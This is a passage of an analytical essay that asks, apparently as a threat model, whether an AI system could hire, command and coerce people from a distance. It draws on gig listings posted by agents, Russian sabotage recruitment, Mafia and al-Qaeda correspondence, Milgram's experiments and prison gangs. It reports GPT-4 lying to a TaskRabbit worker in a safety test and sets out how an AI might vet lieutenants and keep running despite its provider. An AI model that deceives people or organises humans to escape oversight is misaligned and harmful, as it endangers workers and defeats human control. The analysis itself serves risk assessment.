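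There were other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings gave workers an address for submitting results that works only on the poster's own computer. A person reading the text would probably have noticed this mistake, so it is good evidence that nobody checked those listings before they were posted, though we can infer little from it about whose idea they were.

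The researchers call 32.7% a lower bound because a program that operates an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. That is correct for the share of listings posted by automation, but the share that an AI system decided to post on its own could be much smaller.

These listings are easy to misread as more sinister than they are. An agent called Clawdia posted a job to deliver a cold Pepsi to "my human David", its own user, in Barcelona at an exact time, according to the longer quotation in Krook. Mehta and Deshkumar describe the same job as delivering a particular item to a particular person at an exact time, with no apparent human review, and their coders marked it as relevant to security.

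A later study found fewer listings attributed to AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks publicly listed on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The sites labelled the requester as human for 676 tasks, as an agent or bot for 72, and as "other" for 31. Those 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, so a few enthusiasts could account for most of them. Two competing sites were nearly empty.

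The two studies measured different things, so their figures for AI's share, a third in February and a tenth in May, are not evidence of a decline. Users or the sites also supplied the labels, and no one verified them. The February label was useless because it read "human" for all 99 programmatic listings.

Alexander Liteplo, the site's founder, told Pérez Colomé in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings (*Hire a human*, 2026). One requester, a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. Another, who gave no reason in the listing, paid someone €9 to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it.

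That is a small piece of evidence that people will do a harmless task for a stranger without knowing why. It doesn't show that they would do a task that looked risky, or that enough of them would turn up for a plan that needed six people.

YeckehZaare mainly studied the proof that requesters demanded. About 37% of the tasks required a photograph, 27% a video and 31% something that identified the worker. Nearly half required the worker to do something in the physical world. This evidence helps an organiser who can't be there to check the work, but a worker who has sent a video still has it, along with the instructions, and can show both to an investigator.

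Requesters or the site had cancelled 404 of the 779 listed tasks by the time YeckehZaare collected them, though the data don't include the reasons. A cancelled errand matters little to an artist, but it is a problem for an agent whose plan needs several errands to fit together.

### AI systems that have organised events and managed staff

The best-known early case of an AI system hiring someone involved considerable human help. In a safety test that OpenAI described in March 2023, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model wrote that lie itself, but a researcher operated the browser.

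In AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, several AI agents each get a computer, share a group chat and work towards a set goal. In 2025, the goal for four of them was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. That June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. The agents wrote the invitations and publicised the date, but they also wasted hours on a 93-person contact list that didn't exist. A volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, ran the event in person, and nobody had to sign a contract or pay a deposit to use the public park.

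The agents brought a roomful of people together by sending messages. But the audience came partly because an event organised by AI was a novelty, and the agents needed someone there in person, Schiavo, who cared enough to make it work. They would have had no way to replace her if she had dropped out that afternoon.

In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, worked with Anthropic on a small shop that a version of Claude managed in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work, such as filling the fridge. At one point the model told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts.

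In 2026 Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco and a budget of $100,000. Luna found painters online, explained the job to them by phone and paid them when they had finished. It advertised for shop assistants, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It could watch the shop through security cameras, which helped it check the work. Another Andon agent, Mona, managed a café in Stockholm and its baristas. It ordered thousands of napkins and rubber gloves that the café didn't need.

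This is much better evidence than RentAHuman that AI systems can direct workers for weeks at a time. The staff were paid employees, and Luna made many of the decisions. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes such as ordering too many napkins. But Andon Labs had signed the lease, supplied the money and legally employed the staff, whose wages it guaranteed whatever Luna did. The workers could trust their employer because it was a company with an address. An agent without such a backer could copy Luna's job advertisement, but the people it hired would have no one to turn to if they weren't paid.

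### Sabotage by message

Human organisers have tried remote hiring for much worse jobs. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Intelligence officials interviewed for *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) say Moscow has since handed much of those officers' work to outsiders, many of whom it contacts through the messaging app Telegram. Moscow denies this.

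The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the think tank GLOBSEC track sabotage, arson and similar plots in Europe linked to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal connection to Russia's intelligence services. Eleven were under 18. Money was the main motive, and most of those who travelled to another country for a job received only a few hundred euros.

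Many of these recruits knew the organiser only as an account that sent instructions and promised money. An AI system could send the same messages, so what they did is a fair guide to what strangers will do for an unseen employer.

On the night of 20 March 2024, three young men set fire to a warehouse on a London industrial estate and filmed it. One of the units they burned held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old, had arranged the attack for Wagner, a Russian paramilitary group he communicated with over Telegram. Sahuquillo says Wagner reached Earl, while ICCT says Earl's group approached the Russians. Both could be true if Earl answered an appeal that Wagner had posted.

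The three who lit the fire knew that they were burning down a warehouse, but didn't know that they were working for Russia. An organiser who relies on the ignorance of hired hands can easily hide who is paying them, since a message can be sent under any name, but it is much harder to hide from them what a task like arson does.

Earl was hard to control, too. In messages shown at the trial, his Wagner contact was annoyed that he had started the fire too early and without approval, and told him that this would make it impossible to pay him. The contact got a fire without paying for it, but had wanted a better-planned attack. Police traced the car from camera footage and found messages on Earl's phone. He received a 17-year sentence in 2025.

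ICCT found that about 90% of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person, often in a larger group. This doesn't fit the picture of isolated workers who each do one harmless piece. Russian organisers seem more often to have found one person who knew roughly what the job was and then brought in others. The organiser then doesn't have to manage everyone by message, but the local leader has a good deal of power over the plan, and one arrest can lead police to the whole group.

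### How often the sabotage fails

*Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, the first report by ICCT and GLOBSEC, covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the perpetrators carried out 89 of these and the authorities foiled 21, which would mean about four in five succeeded. But European security services say they have stopped more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*.

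The security services' claim is probably closer to the truth. They have an interest in looking effective, but the public count clearly overrepresents attacks that were carried out, because a burning warehouse gets into the news while a plot that police stop early may stay secret for years. An attack can also count as carried out without achieving much.

A failed sabotage operation can expose many people to arrest. In September 2024, two men in Lithuania tried to burn equipment belonging to a company that makes military equipment for Ukraine. Another pair travelled from Spain later that month to try again but couldn't get it to ignite. The organisers also used a middleman in Spain and sent a Cuban to inspect the damage, so at least six people risked arrest.

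The parcel plot of July 2024 used even more recruits. Four packages containing incendiary devices left Vilnius, two by air for Britain and two by road for Poland. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* reports that organisers recruited 15 suspects individually through Telegram with promises of cryptocurrency. One device failed to go off, which left investigators with an intact package to examine. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

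Investigators have often worked backwards from the people who did the physical work, using camera footage, phones, travel records and payments. This can take a long time. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its 2026 update, 29 happened before the second half of 2025 and came to light only later. Many cases may never be solved. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and they rarely identify the perpetrators.

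Ukraine's security service, the SBU, set up a Telegram chatbot for reporting Russian recruitment attempts and received more than 1,300 reports, according to the think tank CEPA. The SBU says that more than a fifth of Russia's recruits were children, and that Russia has been making more attempts with less success. Recruiters who write to strangers have to contact many people who will refuse, and any of those people can report the message.

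Russia can tolerate a high failure rate. Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, explained in The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and use up security resources. Failed attacks might also serve an AI system trying to frighten people, but a system that needed a particular server running in a particular room would gain nothing from a worker who failed.

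Even Russia seems to have found that one-time recruits are less suited to harder jobs. Poland's internal security agency reported in May that Russian services were moving towards professional networks with links to organised crime, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years, according to a longer version of the story on Newswav. One of the three men who blew up a Polish railway line in November 2025 reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence.

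### Children hired for violence in Sweden

Swedish gangs use the same method for shootings and bombings, and many of the people they hire are children. Gang leaders abroad place the orders, recruiters pass them on through messaging apps, and a teenager who may never have met the leaders or the recruiters carries out the attack. Prosecutors had 102 murder-related cases with a suspect under 15 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 31 in the same months of 2023. At the time, Swedish courts couldn't convict anyone that young.

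These figures count cases rather than failed jobs, so they don't give a failure rate. Some failures have been terrible. In September 2023 a bomb near Uppsala killed a 24-year-old woman with no connection to gangs, apparently because the bombers were targeting a neighbour. In October 2024 two young Swedes threw hand grenades near the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen. They missed the embassy, and Danish police arrested them at the city's main railway station within hours.

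Gangs also use this method across borders. Denmark's justice minister said in August 2024 that Danish criminals had hired young Swedes for at least 25 jobs since April. A police force that sees only the teenager has little chance of finding an organiser in another country, so in April 2025 Europol and eight countries, led by Sweden, set up the GRIMM task force to share information.

The task force arrested 193 people in its first six months. Europol said 63 of them had carried out or planned violence, 40 had helped in other ways and 84 were recruiters. Only six were suspected of ordering and paying for the attacks.

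Police usually find far more money mules than mule recruiters, but here they arrested more recruiters than attackers. Murder gets far more police attention than a suspicious transfer, and a teenager's phone often holds the conversation with the recruiter. But the people who gave the orders were the hardest to reach. If an AI system were giving the orders, police who traced the messages to their source would find an account and would need help from the company behind it.

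### What the worker has to know

A worker who doesn't know what a task is for may not have committed a crime. English law calls such a person an innocent agent and treats whoever set the task as the one who committed the crime. Krook illustrates the rule with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but his wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

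In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said that men they knew had hired them for what they believed was a prank show. The men, whom prosecutors identified as North Koreans, flew out the same day. Police used camera footage to find the women within days, and both spent about two years in jail. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one of them in 2019, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and went free that May. So an organiser can disguise even the final act of a killing as something harmless, though these organisers had met the women and rehearsed with them beforehand.

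The rule doesn't protect workers just because they don't know the whole plan or who is behind it. Under a 1950 judgment that Krook cites, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know "the essential matters" that make it one. A jury convicted the three London arsonists of aggravated arson even though they didn't know about Wagner. Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also count as knowing.

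When a human organises a crime through workers who don't know about it, the law can punish the organiser instead of the workers. Krook worries that an AI organiser can't take the blame. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme with hired workers. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, the agent isn't a legal person, and the workers may have known nothing, so possibly nobody is guilty.

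Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in each of five such scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, where the user deliberately sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. He finds no liability in the other nine.

The count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which can't be guilty in any scenario, any more than a gun can. The more important measure is how often no human involved would be guilty, which requires both a user who meant no harm and workers whose tasks were all innocent. Burglary, arson and assault would rarely meet both conditions, because someone has to do something plainly criminal, such as breaking a window. Fraud is a more realistic worry, since people can register a company, rent an office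 and answer its phones without knowing that the business is a sham.

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court could convict them without proving intent. He also expects courts to start asking workers to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents, for instance by questioning a request to accept a huge money transfer. That seems fair for money, where the danger is already well known, but it would be harsh on someone who phoned a library. Workers also can't take special care with AI agents without knowing that they are dealing with one, and in February RentAHuman's own data labelled every agent as human.

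Workers have another reason to be careful, because if the user has hidden behind a false name, the worker may be the only person the police can find. Krook thinks the police would then have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. A worker who understood this might turn down a €9 job that nobody would explain, or at least keep the messages.

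## Orders by letter: keeping lieutenants and couriers obedient

An agent can hire a stranger for one errand and never contact them again, but to run an organisation it needs delegates who will keep following orders, including ones they dislike. Often the delegates' own letters are its only evidence of whether they obeyed.

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It is hard to get a delegate to act as instructed when the delegate has other interests and nobody can watch them fully. (In this phrase the "agent" is the delegate, and the principal is whoever gives the orders.) The principal doesn't know how hard the delegate tried, and usually doesn't know the local facts either. If a lieutenant writes that a delivery had to wait because police were watching the house, he may be telling the truth, or he may have sold the goods. A leader who lived nearby could walk past the house, but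 one in hiding has to believe the lieutenant, ask someone else or punish him on a guess.

### Five delegates and one order

Suppose a leader writes to tell a group to move to new premises. One delegate carries the letter, another finds a building, a third pays the deposit, a fourth tells the members and a fifth clears out the old rooms. If each delegate completes their task nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole order succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the leader sent one such order a week, about 21 would fail each year. For the whole order to succeed nine times in ten, each delegate would have to be about 98% reliable.

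Checks raise the success rate. If the leader learned of half the failures in time to fix them, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the whole order about 77% of the time. But somebody has to report back, which means more letters for the police to intercept or an inspector who learns where the building is.

Rewards help too, since a lieutenant who expects an income for years has more to lose by cheating than someone hired for an afternoon. But payments leave records, and a delegate who works only for money may sell the leader to a higher bidder. Belief keeps people working when nobody is checking, without adding paperwork to each order. But it takes a long time to build, and believers can give themselves away by whom they associate with and the phrases they use.

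Giving each task to two people would raise the figure to about 95%, but, as with hired errands, it would double the number of people who could talk to the police.

### Provenzano's typed notes

Bernardo Provenzano ran Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, from about 1995 until his arrest in 2006, and was a fugitive the whole time. *In the Name of the Godfather* (Merlino, 2013) describes how he avoided telephones and computers, kept meetings to a minimum and sent his orders on small typed notes called *pizzini*. He folded each note many times and taped it shut so that only a number identifying the recipient showed. There were more than 160 of these numbers, and Provenzano was number 1.

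Chosen messengers passed the notes from hand to hand, which was safe but very slow. A parcel from his wife could take several men two or three days to carry a couple of kilometres, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fresh cheese and sweet nothings* (2006).

Marzia Sabella, one of the investigating magistrates, told the newspaper that many of the notes were about settling disputes between mafiosi. Provenzano sometimes declined to decide them. His two deputies in Palermo, Antonino Rotolo and Salvatore Lo Piccolo, disagreed about whether to let the Inzerillo family return from the United States, where they had fled during a Mafia war in the early 1980s. Provenzano wrote that he didn't know anything and left the decision to them. One recipient complained that Provenzano's message "said everything and nothing at all".

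Merlino argues that writing suited this style of leadership because it gave Provenzano time to think and let him present commands as advice. It probably also protected his authority. If he had ruled in favor of one deputy, the other might have refused to comply, and Provenzano could have done little from a farmhouse to discipline one of the most powerful men in Palermo.

He also wrote like a priest, thanking God for good health, hoping that things would go well "with God's will" and closing his notes by asking the Lord to bless and protect the reader. His correspondents replied in the same way. *Devotion and Identity in the History of the Sicilian Mafia* (Merlino, 2015) describes this exchange as a ritual that strengthened the members' loyalty to Provenzano and to one another.

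Some of those who joined in may not have believed what they wrote. Matteo Messina Denaro, a boss from western Sicily, said several times that he wasn't religious, but he used religious phrases in letters to other mafiosi after Provenzano's arrest. In 2007 police searching Lo Piccolo's hideout found notes in which his son Sandro had copied out such phrases, apparently to learn how a boss should write. So the language probably showed who belonged and who deferred to whom, whatever the writers believed.

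The humble tone of the letters is weak evidence of devotion, because Provenzano could have the writers killed. Their requests are better evidence that they accepted his authority. Ignazio Ribisi, a mafioso from the province of Agrigento who had never met Provenzano, wrote to him in 2005 about which of two candidates should take over there, and promised loyalty whatever the decision. Messina Denaro asked Provenzano to deal with a dispute personally, writing that "I recognize only your authority" and that they understood each other without needing to meet.

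Letters like these would be useful to a disembodied agent, but Provenzano had earned his authority in person. He had been a hit man for the Corleone clan, and his former collaborator Antonino Giuffrè told prosecutors that he had opponents killed in an old nail factory in the early 1980s. At a meeting in the 1990s, he also persuaded his closest allies to do business more quietly. Ribisi could trust Provenzano without ever having seen him because so many people around Ribisi already obeyed him.

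### How police followed the parcels

The notes leaked almost from the start. The informer Luigi Ilardo gave police copies in 1994, and Giuffrè handed over his own letters when he began cooperating in 2002, so police knew a good deal about how Provenzano gave orders years before they caught him.

In January 2005 police arrested dozens of Provenzano's followers, including Francesco Pastoia, his go-between with other bosses. Polizia di Stato (2006), the Italian state police, called another of those arrested, Mario Cusimano, a "small fish", but he knew enough to tell magistrates about Provenzano's recent movements, including a trip to Marseille for an operation.

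Police then watched the family home in Corleone. Some of the notes travelled in packages of clothes from the family's laundry business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Luck Finally Runs Out for Italy's Boss of Bosses*. Officers followed one package to a farmhouse a couple of miles away, saw an arm reach out to take it, and went in to find Provenzano at his typewriter. Roberto Centaro, who chaired the Italian parliament's anti-Mafia commission, said that until then "we had always missed a link in the chain".

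A long chain of messengers protects a leader only while nobody can follow all of it. Provenzano's chain had to reach his door because he needed clean clothes. He had also kept many of his letters. A year later, *Cracking the mafia's secret code* in the South China Morning Post reported that prosecutors had worked out the code and that police had arrested several of his associates as a result.

Messina Denaro's followers were more careful. They wrote notes that referred to pigs, beans and fertiliser, and destroyed them after reading, as ANSA (2015) reported when police arrested 11 of his supporters. He stayed free until 2023. But if the letters are destroyed, someone with 160 correspondents has no record of what he told each of them, and can't tell when one of them is lying about it.

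### Bin Laden's letters from Abbottabad

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, spent his last years in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where American forces killed him on 2 May 2011 and took thousands of items. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, examines 17 letters and drafts from the house, written between 2006 and 2011 by bin Laden or people around him.

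They found that he had little control over al-Qaeda's "affiliates", the regional groups that used its name or fought for the same cause. The groups wanted his blessing for symbolic acts such as declaring an Islamic state, but they either didn't consult him about attacks or wouldn't follow his instructions. He wanted them to concentrate on the United States and stop killing Muslim civilians, but the killings went on.

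In 2010 bin Laden asked his lieutenant Atiyya to write a memorandum for the groups to accept formally. They would have to consult the leadership before acting, keep their fighters under control, publish through a central media office and apologise when they killed civilians by mistake. If a group refused to apologise, the leadership would apologise on its behalf, which was about the only part of the memorandum that bin Laden could carry out himself.

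Bin Laden also had to choose commanders from a distance. When the head of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen proposed that the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki replace him, bin Laden politely declined, saying that his side usually trusted people only after testing them on the battlefield. He asked al-Awlaki and three other men in Yemen to write to him separately about the situation there. Comparing independent reports is one of the few checks a leader can make entirely by letter.

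Bin Laden was less careful with a man known as Shaykh Yunis. After reading an impressive letter from Yunis about strategy, he put him in charge of attacks in Western countries, one of al-Qaeda's most sensitive posts. In the same letter to Atiyya, he asked for a report on Yunis's age, education, character and experience, so he had made the appointment largely because Yunis's letter was well written. An AI system could write such a letter, and it could make the same mistake if it chose its own lieutenants from their letters.

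These 17 letters are a small sample selected by American officials. Lahoud and colleagues compare drawing conclusions from them to judging a jacket from one sleeve, and note that nobody can confirm that all of bin Laden's letters arrived. American officials had also at first described his role differently. Five days after the raid, an intelligence official said in a briefing that bin Laden was still al-Qaeda's tactical director and much more than a figurehead (National Security Archive, 2013).

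The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Bin Laden wrote many detailed instructions, so a quick reading of his letters suggests he was in control. His complaints of disobedience in the later letters are better evidence of whether people followed those instructions, since he had no reason to invent such complaints in private.

### Two couriers who wanted to leave

Bin Laden depended far more on two Pakistani brothers than on any commander. They bought his family's food, and one of them carried his letters. *An isolated Osama bin Laden struggled to keep his bodyguards* (Bergen, 2016) reports that by January 2011 the strain had exhausted the brothers and they were planning to quit. A meeting with him went so badly that on 14 January he wrote them a formal letter, although they lived only yards away, asking for time to find replacements. He also asked a confidant whether he knew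 any Pakistanis who deserved "complete confidence". He and the brothers eventually agreed in writing to part later that year or early in 2012.

The United States was offering $25 million for bin Laden. The brothers could have turned him in for the reward, but they looked after him for about eight years and then asked to resign. This is strong evidence that belief, or perhaps fear, can keep a delegate loyal despite a large reward for betrayal, though it didn't make the brothers willing to do the work forever.

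The courier also led the CIA to bin Laden's compound. Prisoners had told American interrogators about a man called Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, who had carried messages for al-Qaeda and travelled with bin Laden, and the CIA eventually traced him there. American officials pointed out that the compound was worth about $1 million, yet its residents burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection. Going without these connections kept bin Laden's messages off the network but made his house look strange.

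Bergen thinks that if the CIA had taken another year, the brothers might have left, bin Laden might have moved, and the CIA might have lost track of him. Bin Laden would then have had to trust two new people with his life.

### Why the Sicilians obeyed more often

Part of the explanation is that Provenzano's orders were easier to obey. He often ruled on matters his correspondents had brought to him, and two quarrelling bosses may both prefer almost any ruling to a war. Bin Laden wanted commanders to give up things they cared about, such as attacks on their own governments, for his campaign against America.

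Settling disputes also gives an arbiter some check on his subordinates without extra effort. A mafioso who writes to complain about a rival is reporting on him, and the rival will usually write in with his own version. Al-Qaeda's affiliates fought in different countries and had much less reason to inform on one another.

Provenzano's lieutenants also had more to lose by disobeying than bin Laden's did. Under Provenzano's rules, nobody could carry out a killing without his approval, so a boss who fell out with him might lose that protection. Bin Laden could refuse a group the use of al-Qaeda's name, but several groups already had it, and others didn't need him. A member of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group that worked with al-Qaeda, compared the relationship to a business affiliation and said, "We have our own funds, our own men." Bin Laden was even asking the North African branch for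 up to €200,000 to fund Yunis's work, which would have made it harder to give that branch orders.

The surviving letters may exaggerate the contrast. Provenzano's archive is full of flattery from people who wanted favours, and the West Point letters are full of bin Laden's complaints. Provenzano's men no doubt sometimes ignored him too, and were less likely to mention it. But the two leaders differed so much in what they could offer and withhold that the difference matters whatever the missing letters contain.

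Most people an AI system could recruit as lieutenants would be more like the affiliates, with their own money, aims and friends before it first wrote to them. It would be in a stronger position if they needed it to settle their disputes. Two business partners might both accept a ruling from a system they thought was fair, and would give it information when they asked for one. But they could stop asking as soon as one of them lost a case that mattered.

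### Milgram's telephone condition

Historical cases can't show how much distance matters by itself, because the leaders differed in many other ways. The psychologist Stanley Milgram came closer to isolating the effect of distance in a series of experiments in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that.

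In one version the experimenter explained the task in person, then left and stayed in touch only by telephone. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the results for this and 22 other versions, including these:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter away, telephone number left | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
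| Experimenter away, recorded instructions left | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Learner in the same room as the participant | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chose the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Obedience fell by almost two-thirds when the experimenter left. With 40 people in each version, that drop is too large to be chance, although the difference between the telephone and recording versions could easily be. When Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, distance from the experimenter still lowered obedience after they allowed for other differences. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland also concluded that the experimenter's physical presence encouraged obedience, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024).

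Coggle's *variations to milgram's experiment*, a set of student notes, gives the telephone figure as 20.5%, which must be a slip, since 9 out of 40 is 22.5%. According to the notes, many participants on the telephone also cheated by skipping shocks or giving weaker ones than ordered. This is a principal-agent problem, because the experimenter could hear participants agree but couldn't see which switches they pressed.

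The last two rows of the table show that obedience depends on more than distance. Hardly anyone went to 450 volts without a definite order, so a remote leader who gives vague hints should expect little obedience. People went along most readily when somebody else gave the shocks, which may be why a courier or a bookkeeper is easier to keep than a gunman.

These results may understate what a real leader can do by telephone, because the participants were strangers who could walk out and never see the experimenter again, whereas a lieutenant usually has more at stake. On the other hand, the experimenter had met the participants in person before giving them orders by telephone.

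### The false policeman

Between 1994 and 2004, a man phoned fast-food restaurants across the United States, said he was a police officer, and told managers to detain and strip-search an employee he accused of theft. Some of the people he directed went on to commit sexual assault. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to a Kentucky appeals court opinion quoted in *Kentucky Court Reduces But Upholds Punitive Award Against McDonald's In Prank Rape Case* (Turley, 2009). Newspapers counted more than 70 such calls in 30 states.

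The best-documented call came to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004, and lasted more than three hours. The assistant manager held an 18-year-old employee in the office on the caller's orders. When the assistant manager had to return to the counter, the caller told her to find someone else to watch the employee. A cook refused to take part but did nothing to stop it. The assistant manager's fiancé then obeyed the caller for about two hours and assaulted the young woman.

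The call ended after a maintenance worker also refused. His refusal made the assistant manager suspicious, and she rang her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. The boss had been asleep. Police later arrested a man in Florida, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

In the strip search hoax, people did terrible things to someone in front of them because a voice on the telephone told them to. This need not contradict Milgram's result, because Milgram counted everyone who refused, while nobody knows how many managers hung up on the hoax caller. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax* says the caller would try dozens of restaurants until he found somebody who believed him. If only one manager in fifty would obey, a caller who tried a hundred would still have about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

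The method also gave the caller some advantages that Milgram's absent experimenter lacked. The caller claimed the authority of the police, stayed on the line and gave one specific order after another. He needed to convince only the manager of each restaurant, who had real authority and passed his orders on to staff used to obeying her.

His control lasted only until someone checked. The Kentucky court upheld $5 million in punitive damages for the victim, holding that McDonald's, which knew about the earlier calls, could have prevented this one by warning and training its employees, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax*. One call to a known number would have exposed the hoax, as it would have exposed the one on the banknote printers in London.

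### What an AI system could do better

The hoax caller could talk to only one restaurant at a time, whereas an AI system could hold thousands of such conversations at once and continue each for as long as the other person stayed on the line. If a small share of people will obey a confident stranger, it could find many of them in an afternoon. But this would be a poor way to acquire lieutenants, because each person would obey for only a few hours, and a company that noticed the first calls could warn all its branches the same day.

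An AI system's ability to write would help it far more once it had lieutenants. Bin Laden asked four men for separate accounts of Yemen and had to wait for a courier to bring the answers. An AI system could ask every delegate for an account every day, compare the accounts within seconds and remember every discrepancy. If that raised the reliability of each of the five delegates in the earlier illustration from 90% to 98%, the whole order would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 59%. The system could also use cameras, as the AI system that managed a shop in San Francisco did.

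Such checking works less well on people who have thought about how to beat it. Two delegates can agree on a story before they write, and a lieutenant can send a convincing picture of a building that doesn't exist. Daily questions also tire the people who answer them, and the messages pile up on the delegates' phones, where police may find them.

An agent that runs as many copies might give a lieutenant conflicting orders and lose his obedience, a problem Provenzano didn't have. In another of Milgram's experiments, two experimenters disagreed in front of the participant about whether to go on, and only 4 of 20 people continued to the end. The copies would need a shared record of what each had said, and anyone who seized it would have something like Provenzano's archive.

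An AI system doesn't need food or clean clothes, and its letters don't have to travel by hand, so nobody could find it by following a delivery. But it does have to run on somebody's computers. If those belong to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own machines and sells access to them, the provider can cut the system off, and whoever pays the bill can stop paying. That person would be in much the same position as the two brothers who worked for bin Laden, and might get just as tired of the role.

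Bin Laden's main difficulty was that his affiliates had their own plans, and he had too little to offer them or take away. More letters would have done little to help. One of his letters to Atiyya ran to 44 pages, and the affiliates understood well enough what he wanted. An AI system could argue with such people more patiently than he did, and might persuade some of them. With the rest, it would need money they wanted or somebody who could punish them for refusing.

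## Threats from a distance: what prison gangs show

Punishing someone who disobeys usually takes a person nearby who is willing to do it. The leaders of prison gangs can't leave prison to punish anyone on the street, and some will die there. Yet several of these gangs collect regular payments from drug dealers outside prison.

The Mexican Mafia, which dominates Hispanic prisoners in Southern California, has perhaps 150 to 300 full members. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Mexican Mafia* (2011), it takes 10 to 30% of the revenue of hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger than itself.

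*Governance and Prison Gangs* (Skarbek 2011) uses federal indictments and other court records to explain how this is possible. The gang has substantial control over prisoners in the Los Angeles County jails, and street dealers expect to end up there. A dealer who refuses to pay this year may share a cell block with the gang's men next year. Jail also brings together members of street gangs from all over the region, so whoever controls it can threaten all of them.

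In return, the Mexican Mafia protects those who pay, settles their disputes and enforces their claims to territory. When a gang won't pay, the Mexican Mafia can often punish it without sending anyone, by announcing that the gang is no longer protected and leaving its rivals to attack.

The gang gives orders as well as collecting money. In 1992 its members sent notes through prisons and Hispanic neighbourhoods threatening to kill anyone who took part in an unauthorised drive-by shooting. Marginal Revolution says these shootings declined soon afterwards, though other things may have contributed.

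Even this gang needs people outside to handle its money, because the money for drugs sold in jail changes hands outside. A gram of heroin that costs $50 on the street sells for 20 times as much in the Los Angeles jails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He built a booming black market empire inside L.A. County jails* (2023).

### The dealer's choice

A dealer deciding whether to pay can compare the tax with what he risks by refusing. He should pay if

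t < p × h

where t is the tax, p is his chance of going to jail, and h is the harm he expects there if he hasn't paid.

In an example with invented numbers, a dealer makes $60,000 a year and the gang demands 20%, or $12,000. He thinks he has a 30% chance of going to jail that year, and he would pay $50,000 to avoid what the gang would do to him there. Refusing therefore costs him $15,000 on average (0.3 × $50,000), so he pays the gang. If his chance of jail were 20%, refusing would cost only $10,000 on average, and he would refuse.

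The harm he expects also depends on how well the gang controls the jail. If he thought the gang had only a 50% chance of reaching him there, h would fall to $25,000 and he would refuse even at the higher risk of arrest.

Few dealers do this arithmetic. In *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Skarbek says that people in prison aren't adding up probabilities, though he thinks they act with a purpose. The rule only requires that dealers who are more afraid of jail are more willing to pay.

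### How a crackdown can help the gang

If p is the chance of jail, a police crackdown raises it. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing followed this thought through in a formal model. Lessing (2016), in *Counterproductive Punishment*, adds the gang's rewards to its threats, and counts what it can do on the street as well as in jail. If paying the gang doesn't change a dealer's chance of arrest, the largest tax he will accept comes to

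T = p × I + (1 − p) × O

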